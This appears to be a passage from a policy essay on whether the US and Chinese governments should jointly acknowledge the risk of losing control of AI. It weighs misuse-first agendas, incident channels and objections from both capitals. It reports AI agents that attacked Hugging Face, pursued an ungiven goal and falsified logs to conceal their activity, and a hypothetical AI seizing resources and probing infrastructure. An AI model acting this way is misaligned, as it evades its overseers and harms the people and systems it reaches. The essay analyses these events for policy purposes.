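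Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 2 + 3*p* on average, and the 4*p* from restraint would exceed that only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A joint statement alone cannot help here. The governments would have to change the payoffs, for example by checking on each other and punishing a breach. As the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 towards 5, the confidence a government needs in the other side rises steeply. At 3.5 it must be 80 per cent sure, and at 4 even certainty gives it no reason to prefer restraint.

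Even in the first game, a government's word is not automatically believable. A government that secretly plans to race gets 3 if the other restrains and only 2 if the other races too, so it also wants to be trusted. Honest and dishonest governments would both gladly sign a statement, unless the dishonest one lost something by signing. This is a reason to name loss of control rather than only repeat a promise of human control. Xi has made that promise many times and gives up little by repeating it. An admission that control could fail would be harder for either leader to disown or explain away, and for Trump it would also mean contradicting himself in public.

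### Which game each side believes it is in

The payoff for racing alone depends largely on whether the winner could control its AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, researchers and industry experts think that the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever better AI, could pull so far ahead that nobody would catch up. The companies closest to achieving it also fear that the process could run beyond human control. The first belief suggests a payoff of 5 or more for leading alone, while the second suggests 3 or less, because the winner would be the first to face the runaway system. A government that acknowledged the risk of losing control would therefore reveal something about its payoffs, which a promise to hold talks does not do.

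American officials have given reasons that fit different games. On 8 September, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This claim about *p* fits the first game, in which better assurance from Beijing could change the US position. The Center noted this possibility but acknowledged that Washington might not change course even if China cooperated.

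Trump gave a different reason. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said after the September summit that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and that he would not slow down. This reasoning fits the second game, in which a leader expects to gain by racing while the other side stops. If Trump meant it, a joint statement would not slow American development, though it could still help officials share warnings.

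The evidence on Beijing is thinner. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the Tsinghua collection, described China's path to general-purpose AI as driven mainly by applications and infrastructure, without betting on the most advanced model alone. A government with that strategy would gain less from leading alone at the frontier, which would put it closer to the first game. But Qi Haotian, who wrote the collection's chapter on military AI, feared that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He said that neither is merely defending the status quo, since each hopes to use the technology to change things in its own favour. That suggests the second game, at least for the armed forces.

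Beijing also has a reason to doubt American offers. The Korea Times reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In the game's terms, the suspicion is that Washington would persuade China to hold back and then race alone. A shared sentence would help most if both governments were in the first game and each wrongly thought the other was in the second. Nobody outside the two leaderships can say whether they are in that situation.

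One of the Center's proposals avoids this problem. The Center argued that the United States would benefit from publishing some alignment and control research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers who used it would be less likely to build something uncontrollable. If that is right, neither government needs assurance from the other before publishing. The argument is weaker for techniques that also make a model more useful to paying customers, since publishing those gives away a commercial advantage.

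### Where the advocates part

Some advocates want a joint statement because it could lead to slower development. Their best-known text is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published in late July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced it with 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down on their own, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helped to attract signatures. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed, thought an effort by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research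 Institute, objected that the letter still played down the danger. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. This gives the companies their own reason to want government backing.

Other advocates want agreement about the danger and nothing more for now. Singer rejects a grand bargain and any deal that would ease US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He would start with how to test models for extreme risks. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks that build a common understanding without negotiating specific outcomes. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026), published in Time six days before the September summit, argued that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss. Sullivan has come to a similar view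 of the timing. At a Harvard forum in October, he said that China was not ready for an agreement on pacing, though he expected that the two countries would have to engage in some diplomacy (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

The disagreement affects what a statement could contain. A statement that mentioned pacing would require Trump to sign something close to the brakes he has refused, and Beijing would look for a hidden attempt at containment. The Center tried to ease these objections by proposing that the presidents commit only to a dialogue about pacing, and by stressing that neither government need agree to a pause. A statement that mentioned only loss of control would require less of both sides, because it would stay close to what Xi already says and to the subjects Bessent has already listed. But it would not provide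 the international effort that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for.

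## The case for leaving loss of control off the agenda

Even a statement that mentioned only loss of control would go further than MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to go. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Schonander is a former American diplomat. In a Brookings commentary published on 14 July 2026, they proposed that government technical experts from both countries meet regularly to share what they know about testing models and making them safer. The two sides would not trade concessions. They wrote that the governments should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

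The commentary suggested a short first list of risks: models that help people carry out cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and "reliability challenges". The last covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), defective code, and mistaken recommendations that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Loss of control is not on the list, although the commentary does not argue against discussing it. The subject comes up only among the remedies, where the experts might compare methods of alignment and "control techniques that keep AI models within safe environments".

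### An exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander were responding to people who wanted more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had called for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Triolo wanted the governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander thought red lines should wait until regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

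Their alternative borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government explains how it sees a particular risk and what it is doing about it, without making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Because the governments make no promises to each other, neither has to guess whether the other will comply.

They interpret the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in the same way. In their view, each government already had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of a launch, so the negotiators only had to settle when and where to say so. By that logic, the two governments could eventually jointly acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI, but only after each had separately concluded that the danger was real. An exchange among experts might help them reach that conclusion, but demanding a presidential statement would mean seeking the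 acknowledgment first.

The proposal also keeps several disputes out of the talks. Export controls and Chinese access to the most capable American models would stay in other channels. Washington would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

### Why misuse looks easier

A terrorist group could use a frontier model against either country, regardless of which one built it. Hass and Chan argued in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that this gives both governments a national security interest in cooperating, even without "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". The damage from an attack would also spread beyond the country attacked. In their May article, MacCarthy and Schonander cited a warning from the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack that shut down much of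 China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did.

Talks about third parties also seem to require no restraint from the governments themselves. Zheng Lefeng makes this point in a response to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Zheng sees the subject's advantage as its aim, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from hackers and terrorists, not to limit Chinese or American AI development.

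Misuse is also easier to describe than loss of control. Officials can list the kinds of help a model should refuse to give, and their police forces have dealt with terrorists and hackers for decades. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants loss of control on the agenda, acknowledged that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways.

Finally, two officials can agree on misuse even if one expects superintelligence within five years and the other thinks it impossible, because both can see that someone might ask today's models for help with a pathogen. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, adds that technical cooperation does not require shared laws either, and compares it to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

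Some polling supports putting other topics first. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or Track II dialogue. The topics with the four best combined scores were weapons that AI could enable, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three scored well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

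But the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Weapons misuse and non-state actors fell below that line. Kimmel's sample was also small and drawn from professional contacts and their referrals. The poll suggests that talks about misuse are more likely to succeed than talks about most subjects, but not that they would succeed.

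### Problems with the misuse agenda

The United States and China may share the threat of AI misuse, but the remedies would not affect them equally. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Almost all Chinese models are open source, which makes the developer's safeguards hard to maintain. Chan wants common guardrails to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out the least restrictive model in either country. To be effective, these would have to cover China's open-source models. The Brookings commentary advises against such coverage because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry. Talks on misuse can therefore avoid limits on each side's own AI only while they remain fairly general.

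Misuse is also harder to define when it depends on intent. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit their companies. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The same problem would arise if one government suspected that a group of hackers was working for the other. Misuse is easier to define for biological weapons, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for help making them.

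The commentary's claim that misuse, unlike loss of control, can be discussed without forecasts has held up worst. The commentary appeared one day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it. When MacCarthy and Schonander were writing, a sceptic could still call runaway agents speculative, but by the end of the month officials had a case to discuss. Agents have now acted outside their developer's instructions, though permanent loss of control over a much more capable system is still a forecast.

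### How far Washington followed this line

The Trump administration was already prioritizing misuse two months before the Brookings commentary appeared, so the idea cannot have come from the commentary. Ahead of the May summit, Treasury officials said that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported on 14 May that the two delegations would set up a protocol to stop nonstate actors from exploiting the strongest models. Such a protocol governs who can use a model and does not cover what the model might do by itself.

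Officials seem to have known about the risk of losing control when they chose to talk publicly to Beijing about misuse. Kelly and colleagues noted that a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent, published that spring, had described a standing effort within the administration to monitor dangers ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse.

The emphasis continued for a while after the July attack. In late August, at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina, Bessent was still previewing guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Center for American Progress. The center also cited a Reuters report that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

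The September talks widened the agenda. After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the AI agenda; MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended leaving them off. The next day, Bessent listed "uncontrollable agents" before non-state actors among possible subjects, *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported. By November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed out-of-control agents among the shared concerns, beside hacking and biological weapons.

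American officials therefore followed the misuse-first approach from May until some time in September, then added AI agents to the agenda without dropping anything. The July incidents are the most likely reason for the addition, though no official has said so. As far as is publicly known, the administration had not adopted the other half of the Brookings proposal, regular meetings of technical specialists.

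### Can "reliability" cover a runaway agent?

The two governments could discuss events like the July attack without naming loss of control by using "reliability," the nearest word in the Brookings list. The word fits some cases well, such as a program that gives power grid operators bad advice. That program has failed at a task its owners set, and they can correct or replace it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, competently pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, they also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Developers usually deal with unreliable software by testing it until errors are rare. That works less well on a system that hides what it is doing, because the tests may not show how it behaves. Such a system also needs containment, monitoring and a dependable way to shut it down.

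A second gap in the Brookings wording is that it covers only errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, while the July attack hit a platform where developers share models. A government that applied the definition literally could conclude that there was nothing to discuss. The list of remedies is broader. It includes techniques that keep models inside safe environments, which are what failed in July, so specialists who began with "reliability" could use it to raise loss of control if their superiors let them.

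"Incident", the word both governments used in September, is a better basis for talks than "loss of control". Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents are either deliberate attacks using AI, or accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. The July attack clearly belongs in the second group. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have the two sides agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review events together afterwards, none of which requires agreement about superintelligence.

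Two scenarios published by Lawfare, an American online publication on national security law, show what a call about an incident might involve. In one, the US military tells the Chinese military that an American system's behavior is unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced AI trained by a company in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

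An official who tells a foreign military in the first call that his own system is acting against his government's wishes is already admitting that his side has lost control of it, at least for the moment. The word "incident" therefore lets the two governments concede that control has failed in a particular case without making any general claim that it could fail. That is probably enough for crisis communication, but it gives them less reason to exchange research on warning signs before anything has happened.

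The same vocabulary can also help a government avoid the subject. Bessent told CNBC in September that the Hugging Face attack was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. This is a reasonable view of legal liability, and in the same interview he proposed discussing uncontrollable agents. But if a government treats every such event as a company's negligence, it can deal with the matter at home and has little to tell Beijing. Whether the wording works as a bridge will depend on whether the two sides choose Triolo's low threshold for an incident or one closer to Chan's.

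### The competition for diplomatic time

Those who want loss of control discussed now reply that there may not be time to start with easier subjects. The Center for American Progress called time "the commodity in shortest supply" for keeping AI under control. It warned both sides against spending their meetings on American complaints about distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) and Chinese complaints about export controls. It did not object to talks about misuse, and thought the American agenda on non-state actors might be an indirect way to approach loss of control.

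The warning can also apply to misuse, however. The two governments held one known exchange on AI in the autumn, during trade talks. Misuse could fill many more such meetings, because cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons each need their own specialists. It could also be discussed elsewhere. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on counterterrorism and cybercrime, whereas no older channel deals with AI systems that escape their developers' control. On this view, the AI dialogue should spend its limited time on loss of control, because no other channel will cover it.

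Defenders of the gradual approach can answer that talks on a harder subject may collapse. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as Kimmel recalls. Qi Haotian, in the same Brookings collection as Chan, argues that small, well-defined projects build working relationships and that trust comes "through practice rather than declaration". But China's suspension of law enforcement dialogues shows that talks on crime are not safe from a political crisis either. Gradual progress also suits a danger that develops slowly, and the attack on Hugging Face took three days.

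There is some evidence that raising loss of control would not have ended the talks. Kelly and colleagues left their April trip thinking there was a basis for structured dialogue on it. But they spoke as private researchers, so their counterparts could be open with them without committing anyone.

Singer offers a way to cover both subjects in the same meeting. He wants the two governments to compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the flaws. He would forbid them to reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. A red team can check both whether a model will help with a weapon and whether it will break out of its test environment, so officials would not have to choose between the two dangers in advance.

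The shortage of time also counts against a joint statement, since even the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Center's proposed briefing on the Hugging Face attack would take an afternoon and require no agreed text.

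## Why Washington hesitates

The Center's briefing on the Hugging Face attack would need little more than Bessent's permission. A joint statement needs Trump's signature, and Trump, his officials and critics outside the government have given several reasons for not signing one. Most of these are objections to agreements that would limit what either country may build. A statement that only names loss of control as a danger would set no such limits, so only some of the objections apply to it.

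### Feeding the case for regulation

In Shenzhen, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed any measure meant to control and stifle super intelligence and would not allow one, according to Ámbito's *Desde China, Donald Trump rechazó regular la IA*. He meant government control of an industry, whereas "loss of control" refers to people losing control of a machine. His supporters could still take a presidential warning about loss of control as an argument for the rules he had just refused.

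This objection applies even to a bare one-sentence acknowledgment. Trump, who calls such fears a hoax, wrote in September of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", the Los Angeles Times reported. If he signed an acknowledgment, supporters of licensing or a pause could quote it against him, however carefully officials had worded it.

The administration set up its licensing system for frontier models without acknowledging the risk of losing control of them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces that system partly to a suspicion that Chinese entities would use American models against American infrastructure. The administration has therefore accepted regulation aimed at a foreign enemy. Acknowledging loss of control would provide a reason to regulate American companies even if there were no enemy, a reason Trump rejects.

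A better reply is that Beijing isn't asking for a slowdown either. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in mid-September China's Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Since both governments have publicly opposed a pause, a text they both accept is very unlikely to contain one. This addresses the fear of what the text might say, but not the fear of how American advocates might use it.

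### Staying ahead as the best protection

On 8 September Bessent said at a Breitbart News event that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggested that he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which may explain his tone. Eight days later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks".

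Companies that worry about safety also make this argument. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum that "you cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times. At a congressional hearing in June, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that the United States should widen its AI lead to get Beijing to accept limits. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks Beijing will accept no real limits while it believes it can catch up. He argues that closing the loopholes in US chip controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.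 He expects that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some of its own, and would comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

McGuire also says that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead (two doublings) would make the leader's models 4 times as capable, and a 24-month lead (six doublings) would make them 64 times as capable. No single number really measures capability, but the arithmetic shows why he expects a longer lead to change Beijing's calculations so much.

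The strategy leaves out that the country furthest ahead would also be the first to face a runaway system. A lead protects Americans from Chinese models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, one of the two furthest ahead. A longer lead would help with loss of control only if the leader spent some of the extra time on safety, and Trump has said he will not slow down.

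This strategy doesn't rule out a joint acknowledgment of AI risk. Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who made the April trip to Shanghai and Beijing, argued for combining the two in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a column for Townhall's conservative readers. Beall was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, and he calls himself a sceptic of broad cooperation with China. He wants Washington to tighten export controls and compete "without restraint" above what he calls a competition floor, while the two governments coordinate below it on weaponised and runaway AI. He asked the presidents for "a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk", and for an official on each side with the authority to build on it.

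### Promises nobody can check

McGuire says that any agreement limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify" and that Beijing would be unlikely to keep it. The Los Angeles Times found the same doubt among senior American officials. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised officials before the September summit to doubt that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails will meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior".

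Evidence supports the distrust. On the day Bessent spoke at the Breitbart event, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models, potentially with the Chinese government's awareness. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. Beall heard much the same in Beijing. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken over a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

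These concerns count against a treaty or a promise of restraint, but much less against a statement that only acknowledges a danger and contains nothing to verify. If Beijing signed such a statement insincerely, the United States would lose little unless it made concessions in return. MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the dialogue as a negotiation over mutual limits, like arms control talks.

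McGuire calls the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons "sensible and important", although no outside inspector could confirm that a person rather than a program would make a launch decision. He says Lima is not a template because he can think of no other military capability where the two countries would give up the advantages of AI, but acknowledging the risk of losing control would not require either country to give up any capability. VOA reported that he told a panel after the September summit that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, though he thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

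Advocates of a bare sentence acknowledging the risk will find Harding's other complaint harder to answer. He wrote that the summit's success would depend on Chinese actions, not on "diplomatic optics, rhetoric, or symbolic deliverables". A sentence that commits nobody to anything leaves nothing to verify, but it is a symbolic deliverable. Adding a duty to report incidents would give it substance, but would also leave Washington with a Chinese promise to verify. Beall's proposal that each side appoint an official is a sensible middle course, since each government can at least see whether the other has appointed someone and whether that person responds.

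Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, accepts that the Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants a negotiated solution, particularly when it feels behind. That is a good reason to expect little from negotiations over limits, but an acknowledgment of the risk requires only that the Party would dislike such an AI, which Remler accepts.

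### What Beijing might do with the talks and the text

McGuire mainly argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs. Beall, who wants the joint sentence, supplies some of the best evidence for this. He reports that all his Chinese counterparts complained about American policy in the same order: first export controls, then limits on remote access to computing power, then the listing of Chinese companies for restrictions. They asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk only after making these complaints.

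Events in 2026 suggest that Washington can refuse to loosen chip controls and still get Beijing's cooperation on AI risk. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls stayed out of the September talks in New York. Beijing still agreed to the incident channel within days, and Xi repeated his call for human control despite the tighter chip rules of November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that, in the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If the two sides did agree on a principle, Washington did not give up its chip controls for it. Beijing may be waiting to ask for concessions, and would have more reason to do so in a negotiation over binding limits, where Washington would want something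 from it.

Beijing could also use the wording itself against Washington. Heritage's best account of this danger concerns a different phrase, "constructive strategic stability", which the two governments endorsed in May as a description of their relationship. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) warned in June that Beijing could call American arms sales to Taiwan a breach of that consensus and use the accusation to justify retaliation. He approved of the White House's addition of "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which made the American endorsement conditional.

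Beijing could use a sentence on AI in the same way. It might argue that a country which shares a danger with China cannot also deny it chips, and Chinese state media have already accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel. The risk depends on the wording. Almost any hostile act can be called a violation of "constructive strategic stability" because the phrase describes how two countries should behave. Export restrictions could not violate the sentence "People could lose control of advanced AI", which only describes a possible event. The problem would come from adding a clause about cooperation. Xi included one in Shenzhen when he said, as quoted by Veja, that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI's safety risks. American drafters who took Harding's warning seriously would keep only the statement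 about danger, or attach a condition as the White House did in May.

The worry about status shows mainly in how Bessent talks. In May he called the two countries the "AI superpowers" and immediately added that America was "the undisputed leader in the world", according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Mediafax's *Plan de siguranță între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that after the New York talks he spoke of greater transparency between the world's number one and number two AI powers. A joint text would give the two signatures equal weight. Washington also doesn't want to lend authority to the bodies through which Beijing hopes to shape global rules, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025.

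Being presented as China's equal can't be a decisive obstacle for Trump, who joined Xi and Putin in a declaration on nuclear war on the day of the Shenzhen talks. The objection to Chinese governance bodies is more serious, but it applies only to a text that mentions them. A joint US–China sentence that named no institutions, including the United Nations, would avoid it if Beijing accepted the omission.

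### The quarrel at home

Trump's advisers are divided, but a senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China". Bessent's role matters because his goal comes closest to an acknowledgment of the risk. In his CNBC interview of 21 September, he said an incident channel was meant to let both sides agree on the most important risks, including runaway agents. But he had also given the starkest version of the case for racing. He seems to see no contradiction between the two positions, and on Beall's reasoning there is none. Trump has done less to reconcile them, and he has accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that having few or no guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine".

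When the dialogue was announced, opinion in Congress didn't divide along party lines. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, backed the administration and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details.

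By autumn, organised pressure for talks came largely from Democrats. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced one appeal on 18 September. Five days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, joined 16 other senators in asking Trump to negotiate a formal agreement. In their letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for testing standards, enforcement of human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed. The senators share Harding's view that an unverified promise is worth little, but they want Washington to negotiate better guardrails, while he concludes that it should be wary of them.

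Others want to go further. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, is behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a non-profit that has advised him on it, wants Washington to press for mutual monitoring so that neither country can build machines that recursively improve themselves. Every objection in McGuire's essay applies to the monitoring proposal, and Trump's objection to regulation applies most strongly.

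A one-sentence acknowledgment of the risk therefore has few likely supporters in Congress. It offers too little to the senators who want verification, and it would still require the president to acknowledge a danger he calls a hoax. The danger itself is less divisive. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, as saying in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do". Beall had told conservative readers in May that a threat from either country's companies endangers both governments. He credited Trump's chip controls with giving Washington leverage that Biden's delegation had lacked in Geneva. That version of the argument is probably the most likely to appeal to the president. Three summits have since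 ended without the sentence Beall asked for.

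## Why Beijing hesitates

The sentence Beall asked for would also need Xi's signature. Xi often calls for human control over AI, but Chinese officials, state media and scholars have their own objections. They mostly object to who is warning about the danger, what the warning is for, and who would decide which systems are dangerous, though few deny the danger itself.

### A limit that favours the leader

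Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A limit agreed today would keep the two countries roughly at their current levels, which favors the country that is ahead.

Some American proposals justify the suspicion. McGuire wants to widen the American lead first and negotiate limits afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument on 12 September in an essay urging companies to slow down. According to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he said that the United States and its allies could slow down only if they first extended their lead over China. He proposed banning sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on smuggling and distillation. He also wanted the two countries to discuss safety, but a Chinese official would see that offer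 as part of a plan to hold China back. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected Washington to use the talks to write rules that would leave other nations permanently behind.

A one-sentence acknowledgment of the risk would not freeze either country's position. Chinese state media have also weakened the argument about a freeze by celebrating how small the gap with the United States has become. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited a Stanford University report that put the best American models only about 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. A freeze at that distance would put China at little disadvantage, though Trump and McGuire both think the gap is much larger.

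Americans fear a trap too. The Los Angeles Times recalled China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington later concluded that both agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage. The newspaper suggested that Beijing might again claim to be behind to win concessions.

### "Fear-mongering" and "threat narratives"

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Amodei's call for slower development over the same weekend. On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the call. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported his answer in English as a warning against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". That wording sounds as if it dismisses anyone who worries about AI.

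Guo's wording is narrower in Xinhua's Chinese report, where he objected to people spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). The reporter had also asked him about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, so he probably meant the narrative that China is the threat. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University likewise told Lianhe Zaobao that China takes the safety risks of AI models seriously but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat.

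The next day, Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to the Press Trust of India's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Within two days, the ministry had rejected the American claim about China and accepted that AI could escape control, so the "fear-mongering" remark does not prove that Beijing denies the danger.

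Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, went further and questioned Amodei's motives. According to Lianhe Zaobao, it called his essay a "Cold War script" and said he was protecting a monopoly in the name of public safety. Other Chinese publications had already made similar accusations. Science and Technology Daily (2026) complained in May that a technology company had no business advising Washington on how to contain China. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University, pointed out that Anthropic had called for a slowdown or pause in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing proves little, since a company seeking investors also has reasons not to tell them its products may become uncontrollable.

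Some Chinese engineers share the suspicion. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to give everyone access to the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that online readers overwhelmingly supported him. It concluded that the Chinese who know the American AI community best were starting to think that community is motivated only by hostility to China. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that experts will make it easier for officials to cooperate.

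Bessent shares part of the Chinese complaint. On 15 September he told a House committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). If both governments distrust the companies' motives, they have a reason to write the warning themselves. The evidence from July doesn't depend on the companies' motives, because METR independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

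### The conditions of 30 August

The account Yuyuan Tantian set out the Chinese terms for talks in a post on 30 August, *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", 2026). Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account often signals official thinking. The post is good evidence of what Beijing wanted Washington to hear, but it does not bind the Chinese government.

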